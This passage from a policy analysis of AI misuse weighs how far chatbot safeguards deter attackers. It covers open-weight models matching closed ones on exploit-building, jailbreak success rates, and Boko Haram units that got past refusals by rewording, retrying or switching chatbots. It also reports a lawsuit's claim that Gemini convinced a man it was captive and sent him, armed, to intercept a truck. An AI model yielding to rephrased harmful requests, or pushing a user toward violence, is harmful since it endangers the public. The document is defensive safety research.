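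The gap on this test soon closed. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and restricted to selected organisations, built 56, a difference small enough to be chance. The exploit-building ability that Anthropic had restricted in April was therefore available for download within about five months. Barry's longer estimate of six to seven months uses GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability instead of this benchmark.

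### What a few months are worth

In the earlier example of 100 attempts a year, an unguarded assistant raised the number of successes from 2.4 to 28.7. If perfect safeguards withheld this help until an open-weight model made it available to everyone, they would prevent about 5 successes if that took 64 days and about 14 if it took six and a half months. They would prevent none after that. These numbers are too high if some attackers wait for the open-weight model.

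The delay before open-weight models match the best closed models is more useful if defenders act during it. AISI calls it a window in which people with access to the closed models can prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If they fix a vulnerability before an equivalent open-weight model arrives, attackers can't use that model to exploit it.

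But after a vulnerability is found, users still have to install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A novice with $30,000 could pay for 30. Five months is also a short time to prepare for a biological attack, since new vaccines and better ventilation usually take years.

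### The cost of running an open-weight model

The weights are free, but the largest models don't fit on an ordinary computer. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to Digital Applied (2026). At one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes of memory, which requires ten data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes apiece. If a card rents for $3 an hour, the set costs $30 an hour. A novice who kept it running 40 hours a week for ten weeks would pay $12,000, a large part of a $30,000 budget. Someone who saved up questions and ran the model for a total of 20 hours would pay $600.

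Buying answers from a company that hosts the model is far cheaper. Digital Applied reports that GLM-5.2 costs $1.40 per million tokens sent and $4.40 per million received, so a question and answer of 2,000 tokens each would cost about 1.2 cents. The host can see the queries and close the attacker's account, but other companies can host the same weights.

| Where the model runs | Gap behind the best public model | Cost | Who can see the queries |
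|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own computer | Up to a year | Electricity, once the attacker has a suitable card | Nobody else |
| Rented hardware | About 3 to 7 months | About $30 an hour in the example | Possibly the rental company |
| A hosting company | About 3 to 7 months | About a cent an answer | The hosting company |

The one-year figure is an August 2025 Epoch AI estimate for models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. The best American model of that size at the time had about 20 billion parameters, according to an assessment quoted in Willison (2025). An attacker with a good gaming computer can cut the price and the risk of being reported to almost nothing for a task that last year's best models could do.

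Open-weight models can be cheaper to use than closed ones, even before adding the cost of a jailbreak. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker would pay more for the closed model only if the open one couldn't do the task.

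### How readily these models comply

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. Two were open-weight models modified to remove their ability to refuse, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of replies were full refusals, and about a third gave useful help beyond what a web search easily finds.

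The results suggest that removing safeguards can eliminate nearly all the queries an attacker would otherwise waste on refusals. However, two modified models are a small sample, and a model that doesn't refuse may still give wrong answers.

Many attackers won't need a modified model. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's own safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple methods, all of which failed on Claude. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker needs only about 1.6 attempts per success on average. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

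Tech Against Terrorism ranked Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, alongside Claude as the safest of the 27 models, so openness alone doesn't determine how a model responds. Two models from the French company Mistral did almost as badly as the modified models, so an attacker looking for an easy option can also choose an unmodified one.

### Which harms substitution leaves undeterred

Better safeguards on a leading model do almost nothing to deter fraud and phishing, because they stop only the attackers who don't bother to switch to another service. These attacks don't need a very capable model and can succeed despite errors, and criminals can already buy help with them from jailbroken services for a few dollars a month.

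Much the same is true of simple violence. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, buying guns or improvised chemical weapons. Someone refused by one model has a good chance of getting an answer from another.

Where hackers go when one model becomes costly depends on the difficulty of the attack. Mozilla judges that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks of under eight hours. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, against a network with no active defenders, the open model Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Strong safeguards on closed models still limit attackers who need that higher success rate, or an ability newer than Mythos Preview's, but it is uncertain how many attackers need either. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*,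 cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, though that is a short time in which to notice an attack and trace it to a particular model.

Biological weapons are the hardest case to judge. Switching between leading hosted models helps an attacker less here, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four it tested. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models on biology, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks.

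Anthropic introduced its biological filters in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as equal to that of a closed model released seven months later. If overall ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, open-weight models have already passed the level at which Anthropic first thought such filters necessary. Deterrence would then work only on novices who need a more capable model than GLM-5.2 or who can't run a model without safeguards. No published test shows how many such novices there are.

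### What common standards would change

A provider that strengthens its safeguards alone bears the full expense and annoys some of its customers, but may hardly change how much time or money an attacker needs, because the attacker can switch to a weaker model. The weakest provider could often make a bigger difference for less money, but has little commercial reason to. This is the argument for a common minimum, such as a number of hours that every hosted model must withstand expert attack.

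In the example, a minimum standard that made every hosted model, including older ones, as costly to jailbreak as the strong provider's would raise the price of the easy task from $967 to $1,867, which is what the open-weight option costs. It would change nothing if a modified model were already free to download. On a hard task that the weak provider's model could also do, the same standard would raise the price from $967 to the expert's $15,789. A common standard should therefore be strictest for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. It could be looser for other abilities, which would spare honest users some refusals but also help attackers who only try the model they already use.

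Standards for open-weight models have to work mainly before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. The delay gave defenders that much more time. Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models and wants governments to focus on how models are tested and distributed, including by tracking the spread of modified versions. If the main download sites removed those versions, some novices would have to modify a model themselves or pay someone to do it. This would do less to stop a determined attacker, because copies would still circulate.

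A standard would also have to cover the countries whose companies release the best weights. By Raschka's measure, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An American rule against releasing such models would have left the 93-day gap unchanged. If Chinese developers had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro and any other models better than Ergo, the gap would have been 177 days.

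## What have real attackers done?

The most detailed evidence of what attackers do when a chatbot refuses them comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria. The group has far more people and money to draw on than a novice with $30,000, but its members used ordinary public chatbots.

### The Boko Haram study

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published a study of the group on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They came from both main factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival JAS, and included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

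The former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the factions used these chatbots before, during and after attacks to identify captured weapons, repair equipment, improve explosives and work out why an attack had failed.

Few of these attackers could have started with much skill. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that one commander first saw OpenAI's logo at a training workshop. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State ran such workshops for ISWAP from about 2023, and one workshop drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that the trainers supplied encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting past restrictions.

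Both factions then set up specialist units to question the chatbots, pass the answers to commanders and manage the accounts. ASIS International says the units had five to 20 people. Dominican Republic Post's *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, describes a 23-person unit working in a solar-powered room. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

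One former commander claimed the group had got answers on everything it asked about. Others said the chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. Trained users then reworded the request, asked the foreign trainers for help, or tried another account or another company's chatbot. Former fighters found the restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive", according to ADF Magazine.

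Some of the questions most useful to attackers needed no jailbreak. When the army dug trenches around its bases, ISWAP members asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former member says that after repeated practice they could make the jump in their next attack. A stunt rider might ask the same question, so there is little reason for a filter to block it. Juelich told the news agency AFP that questions about explosives are different and that safeguards should have stopped them.

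### Did the answers help?

Former members said AI had made bombs more powerful and attacks by smaller units better coordinated. A Google spokesman disputed this for the company's own chatbot, telling The New York Times (*How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*) that Google's experts had reviewed the research and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse".

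Both accounts could be true. The group used several companies' chatbots, so the helpful answers may have come from one other than Gemini. Members may also have credited AI with improvements that came from practice or from experienced bomb-makers. Google has a commercial interest in its conclusion, and former fighters may exaggerate or misremember. Ingram points out in *The Handler Was the App* that the study rests on testimony rather than chat logs and doesn't prove the fighters became more lethal. Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't have carried out without it.

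The testimony is also dated. Most of it concerns 2023 and 2024, with one account reaching into 2025, and developers have strengthened their safeguards since. But a group that switches between chatbots needs only one with weak safeguards. As Juelich told Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), "We are only as strong as the weakest one." FAR.AI's July 2026 search found universal jailbreaks for explosives on two of the four models it tested, so a trained unit would probably still have found a chatbot to help it.

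### Why refusals cost the group so little

The economic model explains much of this behaviour. Islamic State's trainers had already found ways past the safeguards and taught them to dozens of people at once, so each user's share of the work of finding them was small. At 40 hours per person, a unit of 23 people has 920 working hours a week, whereas AISI's experts needed about seven hours for their best-known jailbreak. The expected penalty was close to zero because people already fighting an army have little reason to fear being reported to the police.

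ADF Magazine quotes Steph Guerra, a researcher at the think tank RAND, who argues in a biosecurity report that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with few resources. She thinks higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught are more likely to discourage a well-funded group. The safeguards that Boko Haram met in 2023 and 2024 did not raise the cost or the risk enough to deter it. Its case is weak evidence about a lone novice, who has no trainer to ask and may have a lot to lose if arrested.

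The group continued to use AI only for conventional weapons, although some former members were open to using weapons that cause mass casualties. The unit's success in getting help with conventional weapons doesn't show that it could have got help with biological weapons, help that most developers restrict more tightly.

### Criminals

Threat reports from AI developers are the main source on criminal use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the operations included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, and an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Of the three, the students are the closest to an attacker with few resources. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed state hackers'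 skill advantage over lone criminals.

Expertise may no longer be the main thing a criminal needs. Anthropic studied accounts banned for cyber misuse and found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise their tools, rather than in technical skill.

Many frauds hardly need a jailbreak. An August 2025 report from Anthropic describes a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that creates false identities, all of which used AI. A request for a charming message to a stranger looks much the same whether or not the sender is a scammer, so refusal training does little to prevent this kind of misuse. The developer has to recognise the fraud from the pattern of use, and the fraudster may get thousands of messages from the model before then.

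Some criminals relied on others to bypass safeguards that got in their way, as the customers of Storm-2139 and Xanthorox did.

Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* summarises an analysis of 97,895 underground forum threads by researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They found that criminals used AI mainly in high-volume schemes that need little skill, such as search-engine spam, romance scams and the sale of fake nude images. They also found that safeguards on the major chatbots limited harmful output and that most jailbreaks soon stopped working.

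The forums and the threat reports may both be accurate, because they cover different people. Forums show many mostly unskilled users and their complaints, while threat reports describe the few people whose activity was serious enough for a developer to investigate.

### Lone attackers

Lone attackers resemble the novice in a safety case more closely than Boko Haram does, but less is known about how they used AI. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence. Ingram reports that by July 2026 the list contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The attacks in these cases did not necessarily depend on AI.

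Some suspects made requests that any chatbot would answer. According to DW, the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a dropped cigarette. Neither request helps anyone start a fire. We can learn almost nothing about the cost of a jailbreak from such a history, though prosecutors may find it valuable as evidence of what a suspect was thinking.

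In one case, now the subject of a lawsuit against Google, the user may not have been trying to get around the model's safeguards. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini led a Florida man to believe it was conscious and captive, and sent him, armed, to intercept a truck near Miami's airport in September 2025. No truck came. Google says Gemini is built not to encourage violence and repeatedly pointed the man to a crisis line. The allegations were still unproven when Ingram described them in July 2026. If they are true, raising the cost of a jailbreak would have made no difference.

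### Tests that imitate lone attackers

Researchers have filled some of the gap by posing as attackers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with CNN in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings. According to ASIS International, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 per cent of responses. Some of the help was information an attacker could easily find elsewhere, such as a map of a school campus.

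Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, applied a stricter standard in February 2026. Its testers imitated a lone person asking about biological weapons and explosives, and used only conversation. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) says that specialists with doctorates in chemistry and biology checked the replies. A reply counted as a failure only if they judged it both highly unsafe and practical enough to act on. In one 54-page session, a model helped with every stage from obtaining a dangerous biological material to using it. In another, a model refused a request about a bomb, then answered it after a trivial rewording.

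Getting a forbidden answer through conversation counts as a jailbreak here, but it takes a few minutes and no special skill. Klempner, who works for Alice, describes individual sessions without saying how often the attempts failed, so we can't calculate the average effort per success. The testers may also have known better than a novice which questions to ask.

More recent models have the same weakness, at least for some requests. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that US government investigators got planning information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots that initially refused.

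Ingram notes that in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, presenting a request differently, with the same technical content, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent, which suggests how much an attacker can gain from a second attempt. If every request had those chances of success, the attacker would need an average of 2.4 attempts per answer instead of 5.9. In another 15 per cent of replies, the model expressed reluctance but still supplied the material, so the user did not need to try again.

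These tests show that persistence often works, but not whether real attackers persist. Testers are paid to try again after a refusal, but a frightened or half-committed attacker may give up.

### How attackers responded to obstacles

| Response | Known cases | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded the request | Trained Boko Haram users | A workshop and a few more queries |
| Tried again from another account | Boko Haram, the proxy services that copied Claude's replies | Spare accounts |
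| Switched model | Boko Haram | Subscriptions to several chatbots |
| Bought a service or got outside help | Customers of WormGPT and Storm-2139, Boko Haram | A monthly fee, or contacts in Islamic State |
| Gave up | No identified attacker | Nothing |

Boko Haram appears in four of the five rows because its units could choose whichever response was easiest at the time. A person acting alone could also use most of these responses, since a second chatbot is often free, but would find it harder to get outside help. Klempner cites a study of lone actors in terrorist plots between 1990 and 2012, which found that 52.9 per cent were socially isolated. An isolated person can still read a forum, though, and Tech Against Terrorism's researchers got into one where Islamic State supporters taught each other to bypass AI safeguards.

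The closest thing to evidence for the last row is that some forum users asked for free jailbroken tools and apparently didn't pay for one. Nobody knows whether they abandoned their plans, found another tool, or never had serious plans.

### Why the record is skewed

Someone who asks one harmful question, gets a refusal and stops is unlikely to appear in a threat report, a court file or an interview with a former terrorist, so the empty row doesn't mean that attackers never give up.

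Suppose 1,000 people with harmful intentions ask a chatbot for help. After the first refusal, 900 stop and 100 persist. The developer identifies 40 per cent of those who persist but only 1 per cent of those who stop, because a single question is weak evidence of harmful intent. Its records will then contain 40 people who persisted and nine who stopped. In those records, 82 per cent of attackers persist, but the true figure is 10 per cent.

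Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If better safeguards led 950 people to stop, the number of identified attackers would fall from 49 to about 30. It would also fall to 30 if nobody else were deterred but those who persisted got better at hiding, so that the developer caught only 21 per cent of them.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) highlights that 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware. That may be because attackers mostly want malware, or because requests for malware are easier to recognise than, for example, requests for help sorting stolen files. The study also can't include anyone who used an open-weight model on their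 own computer.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that, apart from one case of copying a model's replies, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable, its best-protected class of public model. Fable's safeguards may have sent attackers elsewhere, but Fable 5 was also available for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers, because of its June release and suspension. Investigations also take time, so misuse in July or August might not have come to light before the report was published in September.

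Interviews are also biased. Juelich could speak only to people who had left Boko Haram and were willing to talk, and they described a programme that their leaders thought worth funding. A study of how terrorists use AI might miss an armed group that tried a chatbot for a week, met refusals and lost interest, because its members would have little to report.

### What data on people who stop would show

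Developers could learn much more from records they may already hold. They could count how many people who make clearly harmful requests try again after the first refusal, after the second, and so on. These counts would help estimate how patience varies among attackers, which safety cases currently take from expert judgement.

Klempner writes that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort a plot requires doubles. He gives no source for this rule, but it could be tested against such records. Under the rule, lengthening a ten-week project to 14 weeks would prevent 29 per cent of successes, compared with 39 per cent in the earlier exponential example.

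Suppose that refusals are a fair measure of effort and that 1,000 people are refused at least once. Under Klempner's rule, 500 of them will be refused a second time, 250 a fourth time and 125 an eighth time. If half of those remaining instead gave up after every refusal, 500 would still be refused a second time, but only about eight would be refused an eighth time. A developer couldn't distinguish the two patterns by counting second attempts alone. It would have to count the people still trying after many refusals, who are also the ones it most needs to worry about.

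A company can't tell from its own logs where people go when they leave. If 700 of 1,000 people who are refused never return, the refusal may have deterred all 700, but if 600 of them put the same question to another chatbot, it deterred at most 100. Companies would have to compare records to find out, which raises privacy problems. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared government officials and representatives of AI companies could share information about threats. She told the Washington Examiner that critical information currently sits "in very different locations".

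Even shared records wouldn't show what users intended. Many people who ask a chatbot how to make a bomb are curious, joking or testing it, and they probably stop sooner than someone with a plan. Counting everyone who stops as a deterred attacker would make safeguards look far more effective than they are. Reviewers could look only at users who mention a target or materials they have bought, but that sample would be small and would miss anyone careful enough to mention neither.
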